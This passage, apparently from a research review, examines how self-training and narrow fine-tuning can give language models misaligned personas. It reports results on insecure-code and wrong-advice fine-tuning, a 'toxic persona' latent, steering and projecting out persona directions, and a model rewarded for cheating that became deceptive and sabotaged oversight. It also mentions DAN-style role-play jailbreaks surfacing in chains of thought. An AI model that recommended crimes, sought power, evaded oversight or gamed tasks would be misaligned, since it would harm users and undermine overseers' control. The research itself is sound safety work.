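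This process ends in a single persona, but gradually. At p = 0.5, a typical step is 1.6 percentage points. After 1,000 rounds from an even start, about 55 percent of copies still contain both personas, and the share of each persona in those copies is spread almost evenly between 0 and 1. In a two-basin landscape, few copies would be in between. If a researcher trains many copies and each ends up with one persona or the other, that result alone is weak evidence of a ridge between the personas, and copies saved partway through training are more informative.

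Even a slight bias in the filter greatly changes a persona's odds of taking over. With 1,000 accepted answers per round, a persona that starts at 1 percent has a 1 percent chance of taking over if the filter is neutral. That chance rises to about 18 percent if the grader accepts the persona's answers 1.01 times as often as the others, and to about 85 percent at 1.1 times. In the remaining 15 percent of cases, the persona disappears by chance before selection can make it common. *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence* (2026) compares the Wright–Fisher process with trained neural networks and finds that the networks behave like that process plus a measurable bias in one direction.

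### Learners that start with a prior

That bias may come from the learner, since some patterns are easier for a network to learn than others. *Language Evolution by Iterated Learning With Bayesian Agents* (Griffiths and Kalish, 2007) studied the effect of such biases over many generations. In its model, each learner sees data d from the previous learner and infers the hypothesis h (a language, or here a persona) that produced it. All learners start with the same prior P(h). Each computes the posterior P(h|d), which is proportional to P(d|h)P(h), samples a hypothesis from it, and uses that hypothesis to generate data for the next learner.

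Griffiths and Kalish proved that the long-run distribution over hypotheses is the prior. The first learner's hypothesis has no lasting effect, and the amount of data affects only the speed of convergence. In their proof, if a hypothesis h is drawn from the prior and data d are generated from h, the pair has probability P(d|h)P(h). Replacing h with a new draw from the posterior given d leaves this joint distribution unchanged, so the next learner's hypothesis also follows the prior. The chain converges to the prior geometrically, provided that every hypothesis can eventually lead to every other.

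The example with two languages also applies to two personas. Suppose that a careful and a reckless persona give the same answer to half of all questions and opposite answers to the other half, and that each makes an error 5 percent of the time. Each new learner sees one answer from the previous learner and starts with a 60 percent prior for the careful persona. If the first learner is reckless, the probability that the next learner is careful is 36 percent. This probability rises to 50 percent for the second learner after the first and 59 percent for the fifth.

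The distribution settles, but a single chain keeps changing character, at a rate that depends on the amount of data. In *Self-Sustaining Iterated Learning*, Chazelle and Wang (2016) derive an upper bound on the chance of a change that falls exponentially with the number of examples. For the two characters above, the chance that a reckless learner follows a careful one is at most about 1 in 1,850 with 20 answers per round, and about 1 in 1.4 million with 40. Such a chain would show persona switching, keeping one character for a very long time and then replacing it within a single round. Chazelle and Wang also show that the chain can keep its original hypothesis indefinitely, with probability arbitrarily close to 1, if the number of examples grows with the logarithm of the round number.

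The result is different when learners pick the most probable hypothesis instead of drawing one at random. In the example, a learner then chooses the careful character whenever the answer fits both, and the reckless one only on clear evidence. The careful character's long-run share is 95 percent instead of 60. Any prior between 50 and 95 percent gives the same share, so learners who only slightly favor the careful character can end up choosing it almost every time. The share now also depends on how much the characters overlap and how often they slip. This version may be closer to fine-tuning, since Griffiths and Kalish note that training a neural network by gradient descent can amount to a search for the most probable hypothesis.

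#### Chains of prompts with GPT-4

In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning*, Zhu and Griffiths (2024) built such chains with GPT-4, keeping the weights fixed and using each answer to determine the data in the next prompt. They ran 100 chains of 12 iterations at temperature 1. In one task, GPT-4 saw the results of ten coin flips and predicted the number of heads in 100 more. That prediction set the coin's bias for the next ten flips. The chains started at 30, 50 or 70 percent heads, and most moved close to 0 or 100 percent. Zhu and Griffiths interpreted this pattern as GPT-4's prior about coins, and it resembled one that earlier experiments had found in people. In another task, chains about men's lifespans started from a maximum of 150 years and settled after about two iterations, with a peak that matched the human one.

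*Do Language Models Have Bayesian Brains?* (Cui and Yu, 2025) gives a simpler explanation for the coin results. A model with no prior that repeats the proportion it has seen would follow the Wright–Fisher process with n = 10, and more than half of such chains would be stuck at 0 or 100 percent after 12 rounds. To separate the two explanations, Cui and Yu varied the starting point, which should not affect where a chain of posterior samplers ends up. It did affect GPT-4o-mini's chains, and the fraction that ended at all heads matched the starting share. It did not affect where chains from Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct ended up, and those chains did not cluster at 0 or 100 percent.

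For life expectancy, the estimates from every model that Cui and Yu tested stopped depending on the starting point, so the same model can behave like a sampler on one task and not on another. They did not test GPT-4, so it is still unclear what its coin results mean. All these chains measured numerical estimates, not the models' values.

### How real self-training differs

The zero-gradient result covers only the first step on a dataset. After that step, the model has changed but the data has not, so further steps move the model towards the particular sample it drew. In the batch with 13 reckless answers out of 100, one step at a learning rate of 1 closes about 9 percent of the gap between 10 and 13 percent, and many steps close all of it. For a single probability that training can set freely, extra steps therefore add noise without raising or lowering the probability on average. A real network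 may not fit the sample exactly, and its errors can be biased in one direction.

Experiments described as unfiltered may also favour some outputs through their sampling settings. In *Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution*, Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) trained language models on their own text for ten generations. They sampled at temperature 0.8 and excluded the least likely tokens, so even their unfiltered condition favoured common text.

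Shared parameters also affect where a model ends up when it trains on its own outputs without a filter. Suppose the model starts out 10 percent reckless on each of ten topics. If the share for each topic changes independently, about one topic in ten ends up reckless, and the chance that all ten do is one in ten billion. If a single persona variable controls all the topics, all ten end up reckless in 10 percent of separately trained copies and none do in the rest. The average across copies is 10 percent in both cases, so a researcher would have to compare topics within each copy to tell the accumulation account from a shared persona.

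Without a filter, a small amount of fresh outside data can keep a persona from disappearing. If 10 of every 1,000 training examples come from outside, half from each persona, each persona's share stays near 50 percent, with a typical spread of 11 points. Countering a biased filter takes more outside data. Suppose the grader accepts reckless answers 1.1 times as often as careful ones, and all the outside examples are careful. If 2 percent of the training data comes from outside, the reckless share settles at 78 percent. At 5 percent, it settles at 45 percent, and above about 9 percent, it falls to zero. Wei and colleagues likewise find that a large enough proportion of reference data leaves a single stable outcome, which the system reaches from any starting point.

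The assumption that self-updating models break most directly is that every learner starts with the same prior. Guo and colleagues satisfied this assumption by starting each generation from the original base model and training it on the latest data. A model that keeps updating its own weights starts each round from the result of the last, so its posterior becomes its next prior.

In the evidence model, suppose the model gives probability p to the careless author, writes one answer from its current mixture of authors, and updates p on that answer by Bayes' rule. Because the answer came from that same mixture, the new p equals the old one on average. So p again follows a random walk with no tendency to rise or fall, and it ends at 0 or 1. With starting odds of 1 to 999, about one copy in a thousand would become permanently careless, and the others would lose the careless author altogether.

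If learners instead returned to the same prior each round, their chain would adopt the careless author in about one round in a thousand, but it would always switch away again. Restarting every round from the original weights therefore prevents a persona from becoming permanent in this model, although the latest batch of data can still bring it back temporarily.

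## Experiments on narrow fine-tuning: does the model become a coherent character?

In most experiments on value change, researchers fine-tune a model once, on data from another source, and then test it. This is simpler than self-training, in which the model influences its own training data. It is also the best-documented case in which training on one subject changes behaviour on others. If the training replaces the assistant with another character, the new behaviour should be as consistent as a person's. For example, a model that gives malicious advice on many topics should also describe itself as a malicious adviser would.

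### The insecure-code experiment

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples. In each one, a user asks for help with a Python task, and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw and no warning. No user asks for insecure code. The researchers then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as how to make a quick buck or what it would wish for. Some of its answers praised Nazis or gave dangerous medical advice.

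In a control dataset, the assistant gives the same flawed code, but the user explains that it is for teaching. Models trained on these examples showed little of the broad misalignment, so learning to write flawed code could not by itself explain the wider change.

The size of the effect depends heavily on the questions. Nadaf reports that Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 percent of samples on eight selected questions, but in only 6 percent on 48 preregistered questions.

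The contrast with the control does not appear in every model. Nadaf trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on both datasets and collected 400 answers from each model. The insecure-code models gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2 percent of the time, and the educational ones 4.5 to 8.0 percent. However, Nadaf found a small difference in the expected direction in the first training step, so the user's stated purpose may affect the model without showing in its answers.

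### Why most answers stay normal

A model that gives misaligned answers 6 or 20 percent of the time has not completely switched persona. It might be a mixture of two characters, with one chosen at random for each answer.

The two rates are compatible with such a mixture. Suppose a malicious character writes one answer in five, whatever the question. All its answers to the eight selected questions might look misaligned, but only 30 percent of its answers to the wider set might, because even a malicious person can answer an ordinary question normally. The measured rates would then be 20 and 6 percent.

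The character may also depend on the prompt. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports that training on the educational dataset did make GPT-4.1 misaligned. The misalignment appeared when test questions contained cues from the training prompts, such as a statement that the task was educational. In another experiment, the training recipes were poisonous only if they contained fish. GPT-4o then gave misaligned answers 8.7 percent of the time when a user was bored on a fishing trip, and never when the trip was a road trip. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that models learn *conditional personas*, which a seemingly unimportant detail can trigger.

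In one experiment, they trained models on bad behaviour under a system prompt that presented the behaviour as acceptable. At test time, system prompts of a similar form brought out misalignment even when they had the opposite meaning. This is hard to explain if the model infers its character from what a prompt means, because a request for good behaviour should be evidence of a careful author. The models had apparently learned to associate misbehaviour with the form of the prompt.

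Adding meaningless text to a question can change how harmful a fine-tuned model's answers are. Li and colleagues added random tokens to the end of the eight standard questions and averaged thirty answers to each version. In four fine-tuned models, the harmfulness scores for a question had an average spread of 52 to 74 points on a 100-point scale. Random tokens carry no information about who is speaking, so they should not affect a model with one settled character so strongly.

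### Wrong advice and rewards for wrong answers

*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) tested whether code was a special case. The researchers used GPT-4o to write 6,000 questions in each of eight subjects: health, law, education, careers, personal finance, car maintenance, mathematics and science. They also used it to write correct, obviously wrong and subtly wrong answers. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on each set of answers and tested the resulting models on 44 questions. Their definition of misalignment, stricter than the original one, required malicious intent or the promotion of illegal or unethical acts.

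Every set of wrong answers produced broad misalignment, and no set of correct answers did. In one example from OpenAI's *Toward understanding and preventing misalignment generalization* (2025), a user asked for ten quick ways to make money. The original GPT-4o began with freelance work and selling valuables, while the model fine-tuned on wrong car-maintenance advice began with robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money.

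The rates were often much higher than with code. Training on subtly wrong health advice gave a misalignment score of 61.5 percent, compared with 17.7 percent for insecure code. Narrowly fine-tuned models therefore do not always give mostly normal answers. Wang and colleagues attribute the difference to how they generated the data and to the code model's tendency to answer in code, which their grader did not count as misaligned. Among models in the GPT-4o family large enough to stay coherent, those pretrained with more compute generally became more misaligned.

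Fine-tuning on wrong answers must do more than undo a model's training to refuse harmful requests. Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment on a version of GPT-4o that had never received this training. Before fine-tuning, this version scored 7 percent for misalignment because of a few narrow problems, such as suggesting suicide to vulnerable users. After fine-tuning, it became about as misaligned as the ordinary version did.

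The model might also be copying a malicious tone from the training answers, which came from a model instructed to be wrong. Reinforcement learning avoids this problem because the model learns from its own answers. OpenAI's reasoning model o3-mini answered questions about code, health, law or car maintenance, and a grader rewarded inaccurate answers with only a numerical score. Misalignment still increased during training, and it was stronger in a version of o3-mini without safety training. Wang and colleagues conclude that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it. Later checkpoints also became less coherent, so the team reported results from the last checkpoint where less than 5 percent of answers were incoherent.

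This experiment is closer to self-updating than the insecure-code one, because the model learned from its own outputs. But the grader was still external and was designed to reward errors.

#### A "bad boy persona"

Reasoning models write out a chain of thought before they answer. The original o3-mini often referred to its role as ChatGPT in its chain of thought. After reinforcement learning on wrong answers, in some chains of thought it named a different character, such as a "bad boy persona", "AntiGPT" or "DAN" ("Do Anything Now"), a character that users ask models to play to get around their safety training. OpenAI describes the model as occasionally "misremembering" its role.

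These chains of thought are the most direct evidence that a model has adopted another character. But the model mentioned another character in fewer than one chain of thought in ten, though more often when it had been rewarded for wrong answers than for correct ones, and the names varied. Because DAN was already a familiar way to get harmful answers from a chatbot, the model may have used the name to justify an answer it would have given anyway.

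#### Different data, different misbehaviour

If every harmful dataset selected the same character, the resulting models should misbehave in the same ways, though perhaps not equally often. Wang and colleagues tested this with a wider set of questions. The table gives some of their scores, as percentages, for models trained on subtly wrong answers or on insecure code. The original GPT-4o scored 0 or 1 on each of these tests.

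| Misbehaviour | Mathematics | Science | Health | Cars | Insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommending illegal acts | 86 | 83 | 84 | 85 | 14 |
| Factual errors | 87 | 87 | 83 | 61 | 12 |
| Power-seeking | 79 | 68 | 71 | 59 | 33 |
| Avoiding oversight | 45 | 35 | 16 | 6 | 13 |
| Ranking résumés incorrectly | 60 | 47 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The advice models have much in common, especially how readily they recommend illegal acts. The insecure-code model scores about a sixth as high as the mathematics model for illegal recommendations but more than two fifths as high for power-seeking, so it is not simply a weaker version of the advice models. The advice models differ from one another on the résumé test. A résumé ranking can be right or wrong, like a sum, so training on wrong mathematics may have taught a habit of answering such tasks wrongly, which need not be part of a malicious character.

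Wang and colleagues found features inside GPT-4o, including one for a "toxic persona", but no single feature reproduced any of these profiles. They trained another model to cheat on real programming tasks, and it scored zero on the main misalignment test but became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight. These differences are hard to reconcile with a single alternative character. They could come from several characters, or from one character combined with habits specific to each dataset.

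### Harmless data and political identity

Even harmless training data can change a model's apparent identity, as the experiment with archaic bird names showed. In a more practical setting, Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on small sets of answers about one subject. One set contained answers to 200 economics questions from a free-market viewpoint. The answers were factually defensible, used dry academic prose and never mentioned a party or politician. Other sets contained left-leaning or balanced answers to the same questions.

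The researchers then had another model score the political leaning of answers on other subjects. Training on right-leaning economics answers moved answers on most of these subjects to the right, and left-leaning training moved them to the left. The shift extended to criminal justice and even food choices. Accuracy on a set of mathematics problems stayed within one percentage point of the original model's. Graham and colleagues conclude that the model infers an ideological identity from the training answers and applies it to other subjects.

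Their experiments on musical taste support this conclusion. They trained a model on 100 conversational answers that favoured country music and contained no political content. On questions that invited hard-right views, its extremity score rose from 0.09 to 0.65 on a scale from 0 to 1. Style can have a similar effect. They trained another model on accurate answers about food safety written in the voice of a wellness magazine, and its score for challenging users' dangerous delusions fell from 0.74 to 0.58. Both results fit the evidence model, because taste and tone provide information about an author.

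Other results do not fit a coherent ideology. The right-leaning economics training raised extremity from 0.09 to 0.28 on questions that invited hard-right views, but also from 0.11 to 0.31 on questions that invited hard-left ones. A committed conservative would not become more extreme in both directions, so the training may have made the model more responsive to leading questions as well as more conservative. Right-leaning training also produced a preference for the literal direction "right", which looks more like an association between two meanings of the word than a political trait.

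Graham and colleagues also placed five training examples in a prompt and found a smaller shift in the same direction as after fine-tuning. The fine-tuned models saw 50 to 200 examples four times each, so an account based on accumulated evidence would also predict a larger shift after fine-tuning. The difference in size therefore does not show that fine-tuning works in a fundamentally different way from prompting.

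### Behaviour and self-description

The most direct test of coherence compares a model's behavior with its descriptions of itself. *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona* fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct separately on six datasets: insecure code and bad financial, medical, sports, legal and security advice. Each model answered 350 questions about subjects such as discrimination and dangerous activities, ten times each. A judge rated every answer from 1 to 5 for harmfulness, and ratings of 4 and 5 counted as harmful.

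Next, they showed each model descriptions of two AI systems, one clearly aligned and the other clearly misaligned, and asked which it resembled more. They also showed each model one of its own earlier answers beside an answer of opposite harmfulness written by the original Qwen model, and asked which it would be more likely to give.

The models trained on financial, medical and sports advice gave at least one harmful answer to between 87 and 93 percent of the questions. They chose the misaligned description in 96 to 100 percent of trials. They picked their own harmful answers as theirs 88 to 99 percent of the time, but picked their harmless ones no more often than chance. The researchers call these *coherent-persona* models.

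By contrast, the models trained on insecure code, legal advice and security advice gave at least one harmful answer to 65, 92 and 97 percent of the questions respectively, but always chose the aligned description. The insecure-code model labeled 97 percent of its harmless answers as its own, but only 14 percent of its harmful ones. The researchers call such models *inverted-persona* models.

Llama 3.1 70B showed the same division less sharply. After training on financial, medical and sports advice, it chose the misaligned description 76 to 95 percent of the time, compared with 1 to 14 percent after training on the other datasets.

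Some of the apparent contradiction may come from counting only the worst of ten answers to each question. If a model gave a harmful answer 10 percent of the time to every question, about 65 percent of questions would get at least one harmful answer in ten attempts. The insecure-code model may therefore answer harmlessly nine times out of ten, in which case its description of itself as aligned would be largely accurate. This explanation works less well for the security model, which must give harmful answers at least 30 percent of the time on average to reach 97 percent.

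The inverted pattern could also come from a coherent but dishonest character. Someone who hides flaws in code would probably deny being harmful and disown the evidence. The researchers suggest instead that training changed the behaviour but had little effect on the traits that shape self-description. In a preliminary analysis of activations, they found nearly perpendicular directions for harmful behaviour and self-assessment. But they found this in every model, including those whose behaviour and self-description matched, so it can't explain the mismatch in the others.

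It is also unclear whether the subject of the training data caused the difference. The three datasets that produced coherent-persona models came from the same earlier project, and the others came from elsewhere, so how the examples were written may matter more than whether they concern money or law. The researchers used only one random seed, so the results do not show how much the outcome varies between training runs.

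### Can the model still play other characters?

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that a model may lose some of its ability to represent characters, in addition to any change in the assistant. They call this loss *persona-model collapse*. To test for it, they fine-tuned GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and two large Qwen models on insecure code, and trained separate copies on secure code as controls.

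Each model played 100 characters and, as each one, rated 30 items from a morality questionnaire ten times on a scale from 0 to 5. Training on insecure code made the ratings more extreme. GPT-4o gave a 0 or a 5 in 19 percent of its answers before fine-tuning, 48 percent after training on secure code and 73 percent after training on insecure code.

Costa and Vicente summarise the ratings with two measures. One is *susceptibility*, the standard deviation of the characters' average ratings, averaged over the questions. It rose by 70 percent on average after insecure-code training. More extreme ratings can raise susceptibility even if the model distinguishes no more groups of characters, so the rise may not contradict their hypothesis, although it means the characters moved further apart. If half the characters answer 2 and half answer 3, the standard deviation is 0.5. If they answer 0 and 5 instead,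 it is 2.5, although the model still distinguishes only two groups.

*Robustness* is one divided by the average standard deviation of a character's repeated answers to the same question. It fell by 75 percent after insecure-code training, so the average standard deviation quadrupled. It also fell by 60 percent after secure-code training, so much of the instability does not come from harmful data.

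Most of the unstable ratings moved by only one point after secure-code training, while many moved by two or more after insecure-code training. In GPT-4o, ratings varied by at least four points for 109 of the 3,000 combinations of character and question after insecure-code training, compared with two after secure-code training and none before fine-tuning.

These large changes are striking because Costa and Vicente sampled at a temperature of 0.1, which makes a rating that is twice as likely as another at temperature 1 about 1,000 times as likely. For repeated answers to vary by four points, the model must give nearly equal probabilities to almost opposite ratings. This could be a sign of damage, but a mixture of two characters with opposing views would have the same effect.

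A general loss of ability does not explain the results. None of the four models showed a clear drop in accuracy on a broad test of knowledge. GPT-4o also answered all 300 items correctly in a simple lookup task with the same response format. On a personality questionnaire, its share of extreme ratings rose from 30 to 60 percent after insecure-code training but was about 27 percent after secure-code training.

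The evidence from the Qwen models is weaker. Qwen3's coherence score in ordinary conversation fell from 98.8 to 51.2 after insecure-code training and to 45.6 after secure-code training. Gentler training on bad medical, financial and sports advice increased susceptibility by only 4 to 16 percent in the two Qwen models that Costa and Vicente tested, and several of these increases were small relative to their standard errors. The intensity of the training may therefore account for part of the effect.

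Costa and Vicente also asked the models for moral ratings without giving them a role. Most of the insecure-code models rated nearly every moral concern highly, including care and fairness, which the original models rated low when playing a toxic character. The insecure-code models' answers therefore don't match those of a toxic character, just as the Qwen model trained on insecure code did not describe itself as a villain.

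#### How the space of roles changes

If the model confuses its characters, their activations might vary along fewer directions. Costa and Vicente measured this in Qwen3-235B with the participation ratio,

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

where each λᵢ is the variance along one direction. If the variance is equal in k directions and zero in all others, the ratio is k. It does not change when every character moves by the same amount, so a uniform shift towards malice would leave it untouched. At the final layer, the ratio fell to 10.5 percent below the original model's after insecure-code training, about seven points more than the change after secure-code training. Averaged over all 94 layers, the difference was only half a point, and each result came from a single training run.

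Measurements on smaller open models show the opposite. Researchers compared between 48 and 200 roles in each model family before and after narrow fine-tuning. The participation ratio increased in every fine-tuned model, including a control that had stayed aligned and another that had become incoherent but not misaligned. The studies used different models and extracted activations differently, so a drop in the number of directions cannot yet be treated as a general sign of emergent misalignment.

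The controls also show why comparing a fine-tuned model only with the original can mislead. Most of the change in the smaller models was a single shift shared by all roles, and the aligned control shifted too, so such a shift is not by itself evidence of misalignment. The assistant's movement relative to the other roles was more informative. Within each family, the further the assistant had moved, the more misaligned the model was. This fits the idea that fine-tuning changes the assistant in particular, but only the Qwen family included enough models for a meaningful statistical test.

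### One character, several characters or damage

The best evidence for one coherent character comes from the models trained on bad financial, medical and sports advice, because their behaviour matches their self-descriptions. The chains of thought that mention a "bad boy persona" are weaker evidence. Insecure code, the best-known example, is weak evidence for a complete change of character, because models trained on it have relatively low misalignment rates and the Qwen model described itself as aligned.

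The misbehaviour varies in kind and depends on the prompt, which suggests several characters, or habits that do not belong to any character. The unstable role-play is better evidence of damage, particularly after training on code, although the secure-code controls show that harmless training causes much of the instability. These outcomes can also occur together, since a model could learn to play a malicious assistant while becoming worse at playing other characters.

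Comparing models before and after training cannot show whether the change was gradual or sudden, because either path could lead to the same final scores.

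## Interventions on persona directions inside the network

If one persona drives behaviour on many topics, the network should represent that persona internally, and changing the representation should change behaviour on all those topics together. Researchers test this by finding a persona direction in the activations and adding or removing it. Unlike ordinary fine-tuning, this lets them choose how far to move the model along that direction.

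### Finding a persona direction

Subtracting the average activations of careful answers from those of reckless answers gives a direction, but that direction also reflects every other difference between the two sets of answers, such as length and wording. Nadaf avoided this problem by having Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct read the same answer under two descriptions of its writer:

1. The model answers a question under a neutral system prompt.
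2. The model reads this answer again, once after a prompt that describes a dangerously reckless writer and once after a prompt that describes a carefully cautious one.
3. At each layer, Nadaf averages the activations over the answer's tokens and subtracts the cautious average from the reckless one.
4. A singular value decomposition, which finds the directions that account for most of the variation in a set of vectors, reduces the differences from 12 questions and 24 layers to four directions.

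The answer is identical in both readings, so the difference comes from the description of the writer. The model might not act on that description, so the method needs a separate test of behaviour.

Nadaf repeated the procedure for medicine, finance, sports and code. The overlap between two of the resulting subspaces is the average of cos²θᵢ over the four angles θᵢ between them, which is 1 if they coincide and 0 if they are perpendicular. The average overlap between subjects was 0.513, compared with 0.0008 for random subspaces. The part shared by all four subjects had an overlap of only 0.18 with a subspace that Nadaf built in the same way from contrasts in style, which suggests that the directions do not just represent any difference in how reckless people write.

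This method requires a researcher to choose the trait in advance. A *sparse autoencoder* doesn't. It is a separate network that learns to rewrite each activation vector a as

a ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

where b is a constant vector, each dᵢ is a learned direction, and each fᵢ is the strength of that direction in the current text. Training favours accurate reconstructions in which nearly all the strengths are zero. The directions are called features or latents, and ideally each one corresponds to a single recognisable concept. One such autoencoder for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct turns vectors of 4,096 numbers into about 131,000 features, with about 64 active at a time. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most. To find persona features, they run a model on the same questions before and after fine-tuning and look for features whose average strength has changed.

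### The "toxic persona" latent

Wang and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million latents on activations from the middle layer of GPT-4o. They compared the original GPT-4o with nine versions trained on insecure code or obviously wrong answers, and ranked the latents by how much their activation on 44 questions increased after this training. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that controlled misalignment most strongly while leaving at most 10 percent of answers incoherent.

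The most powerful of these latents had the tenth-largest increase. In pretraining text, it is most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. It is also active on role-play jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get around safety training by having the model play a character. Wang and colleagues named it the "toxic persona" latent. Adding it to the original GPT-4o raised the misalignment score from 0 to 57 percent, about as much as training on wrong advice did. Subtracting it from the fine-tuned models suppressed their misalignment.

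The latent's activation also separated all the models trained on wrong answers from all those trained on correct ones. This is partly because the researchers had searched for latents that rose in some of the misaligned models. They did not use the models trained on subtly wrong or correct answers to rank the latents, so those models provide a fairer test. The latent can also rise before the misalignment score does, and it was more active in the model that had learned to cheat on programming tasks, even though that model's misalignment score was zero.

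Steering with this latent led GPT-4o to recommend illegal acts in 54 percent of tests but produced no factual errors, which were common in the models trained on wrong advice. Six of the other nine latents relate to sarcasm, mockery or understatement. Training on obviously wrong answers tended to activate two sarcasm latents, while training on subtly wrong answers activated one for understatement. Fine-tuning therefore seems to amplify different combinations of features depending on the dataset.

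### Removing and injecting a persona

Nadaf tested whether a persona subspace is necessary for broad misalignment to develop. The subspace came from the original model, before any harmful fine-tuning. While training the model on narrowly bad advice, Nadaf replaced the activations h at three layers with

h − QQᵀh

where the columns of Q are the persona directions at that layer. This sets at most four of the 5,120 coordinates to zero and leaves the others unchanged. After training, Nadaf switched the projection off and tested the model normally.

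Projecting out the persona directions reduced the share of misaligned answers from 27.7 percent to zero, with none among 2,100 answers. Projecting out a random subspace of the same size left the rate at 27.5 percent. The persona directions overlapped considerably with the model's assistant direction, but the rate was still zero when the overlapping part was removed before the experiment.

The projection also eliminated the narrow behaviour, as a measure of how consistently the model gave the bad advice it had learned fell from 0.902 to 0. This result is hard to interpret because the measure uses the same alignment scores as the test for broad misalignment, so anything that raises those scores lowers the measure. The model may also rely on the same persona to give reckless advice in one field as it does to give it in every field. Nadaf did not test whether the trained model could still portray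 a bad character on request, so the projection may have removed a more general ability to represent characters.

In the opposite experiment, Nadaf added increasing amounts of the leading persona direction to the original model, with no fine-tuning. The misalignment rate rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 percent, and at least 98 percent of answers remained coherent. A random vector of the same length had no such effect. At the largest amount, the steered model was more misaligned than the fine-tuned one.

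Removing the directions after training is less effective. When Nadaf applied the projection only while a fine-tuned model was answering, misalignment fell by 36 percent (confidence interval 17 to 52 percent). In *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, Drake and Eberstadt (2026) found a larger reduction in a version of Qwen2.5-32B trained on bad medical advice. Removing the model's own persona direction lowered the misalignment rate from 21.4 to 9.8 percent, while removing a random direction left it near 22 percent. In both cases, something other than the removed directions must have caused the remaining misalignment.

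Drake and Eberstadt also transplanted a persona direction from a harmfully fine-tuned model into models that shared its pretraining but not its harmful fine-tuning. Averaged over three training runs, 2.83 percent of the recipients' answers were misaligned, compared with about 1.1 percent for random directions. The effect is small, but harmful fine-tuning of the recipients cannot explain it. The result also varied by recipient, and the ordinary instruction-tuned model gave no misaligned answers in 800 attempts when steered with this direction. However, a different persona direction of the same length, extracted from that model, raised its rate of misaligned answers to 11.5 percent.

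#### Why steering away can backfire

Drake and Eberstadt fully fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on bad medical advice while steering its activations away from the persona direction. When they then tested it without steering, its misalignment rate was 49.7 percent, compared with 24.2 percent after ordinary training. In the 32-billion-parameter model, the same steering raised the rate from 19.2 to 28.4 percent. Steering with random directions didn't raise the rate in either model.

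They suggest that the training algorithm compensates for the steering. Suppose fitting the bad advice requires a persona coordinate of 3. If steering subtracts 2, training must raise the weights' contribution to 5, and the coordinate rises to 5 when the steering stops. Nadaf's projection sets the coordinate to zero whatever the weights contribute, so increasing their contribution has no benefit.

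Projection can also reduce misalignment without eliminating the narrow behavior being trained. Drake and Eberstadt applied a projection while training the 32-billion-parameter model on insecure code with a LoRA adapter. Among coherent prose answers, 2.0 percent were misaligned, compared with 5.1 percent in a control that removed a random direction. The model still wrote insecure code in 8.0 percent of its coherent code answers, compared with 10.4 percent in the control. Insecure code may depend less on a harmful character than bad advice does, and researchers can score it separately from alignment.

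The training method also matters. Training the instruction-tuned model on insecure code led to misaligned answers 3.4 percent of the time with LoRA and 0.3 percent when all the weights were updated. With bad medical advice, the rate was above 20 percent for both methods. Drake and Eberstadt propose that LoRA's small adapter reuses the existing persona because it lacks the capacity to learn insecure coding separately. A self-updating model could therefore change differently on the same data depending on how it updates its weights. The evidence for this difference between methods comes almost entirely from one model family.

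### The first training step

In the accumulation account, the product g_B · u predicts how much a weight update changes an unrelated behaviour. Nadaf measured this product for the first step of fine-tuning. The behaviour was a margin,

M = log p(misaligned answer) − log p(aligned answer)

for pairs of answers of similar length to questions unrelated to the training data.

The first step on insecure code raised the margin about 7 percent more than the first step on the same code with an educational request. The difference was positive in 69 percent of 75 groups of questions. The inference account predicts this effect of intent. Adding prompt text that made the bad code unsurprising also reduced the effect on the margin, while a scrambled version of the same length had about a tenth as much influence.

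However, most of the first step's effect had nothing to do with intent. A step on ordinary, harmless chat and a step on insecure code that no longer matched the requests both pointed more strongly towards the misaligned answers than a step on the original insecure code did. Nadaf could not explain this shared effect, which fits the accumulation account better than the account in which the model revises its estimate of the author.

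The margin continued to rise during training on insecure code. The average increase was 37.4 nats (units of natural-log probability) after 20 steps and 39.5 after 375, so about 95 percent of the rise happened in the first 20 steps. The educational version showed almost the same pattern, with increases of 34.5 and 35.0 nats. An abrupt early rise in this margin, which might look like a persona switch, is therefore not specific to learning from a bad author. For both kinds of data, the first-step measurement also predicted which questions would change most, with a correlation of about 0.8.

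### Failed attempts to edit the weights

Nadaf first removed the component along the persona directions from every weight update during training. Although the persona subspace was very important in the activations, this filter barely changed the misalignment rate, which was 26.6 percent with it and 26.7 percent without it. Weight changes in other directions can evidently still produce the persona in the activations.

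Three attempts to repair a model after training also failed. In the first, Nadaf tried to separate a general harmful disposition from the ability to portray a bad author, but removing the supposed disposition reduced the ability at least as much. In the second, Nadaf subtracted the persona component, which made up only 0.3 percent of the total weight change, from the fine-tuned weights. This did not selectively reduce broad misalignment.

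The third edit removed the persona directions from the matrices that write to the activations. Nadaf then measured how much of the persona had to be injected to bring the misaligned behaviour back. The amount was the same as before the edit, and about 97 percent of the persona structure extracted from the edited model lay inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear, so the model could still represent the persona.

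All three edits used the same method to translate activation directions into weights, so a different one might work. Nadaf did find a group of directions where harmful weight changes were concentrated. Blocking updates in those directions during training reduced the margin for misaligned answers by 0.54 nats, compared with 0.15 for a random group, but it also damaged the model's ability to portray a bad author on request.

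### One shared direction or several

If a single persona switch caused broad misalignment, different harmful datasets should move the activations in the same direction. Nadaf found that the shifts in three models trained on bad medical, financial and sports advice had a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for random adapters. Training on bad financial advice also raised the misalignment margin for medical questions by 51 nats, although training on bad medical advice raised the margin for financial questions by only 11.

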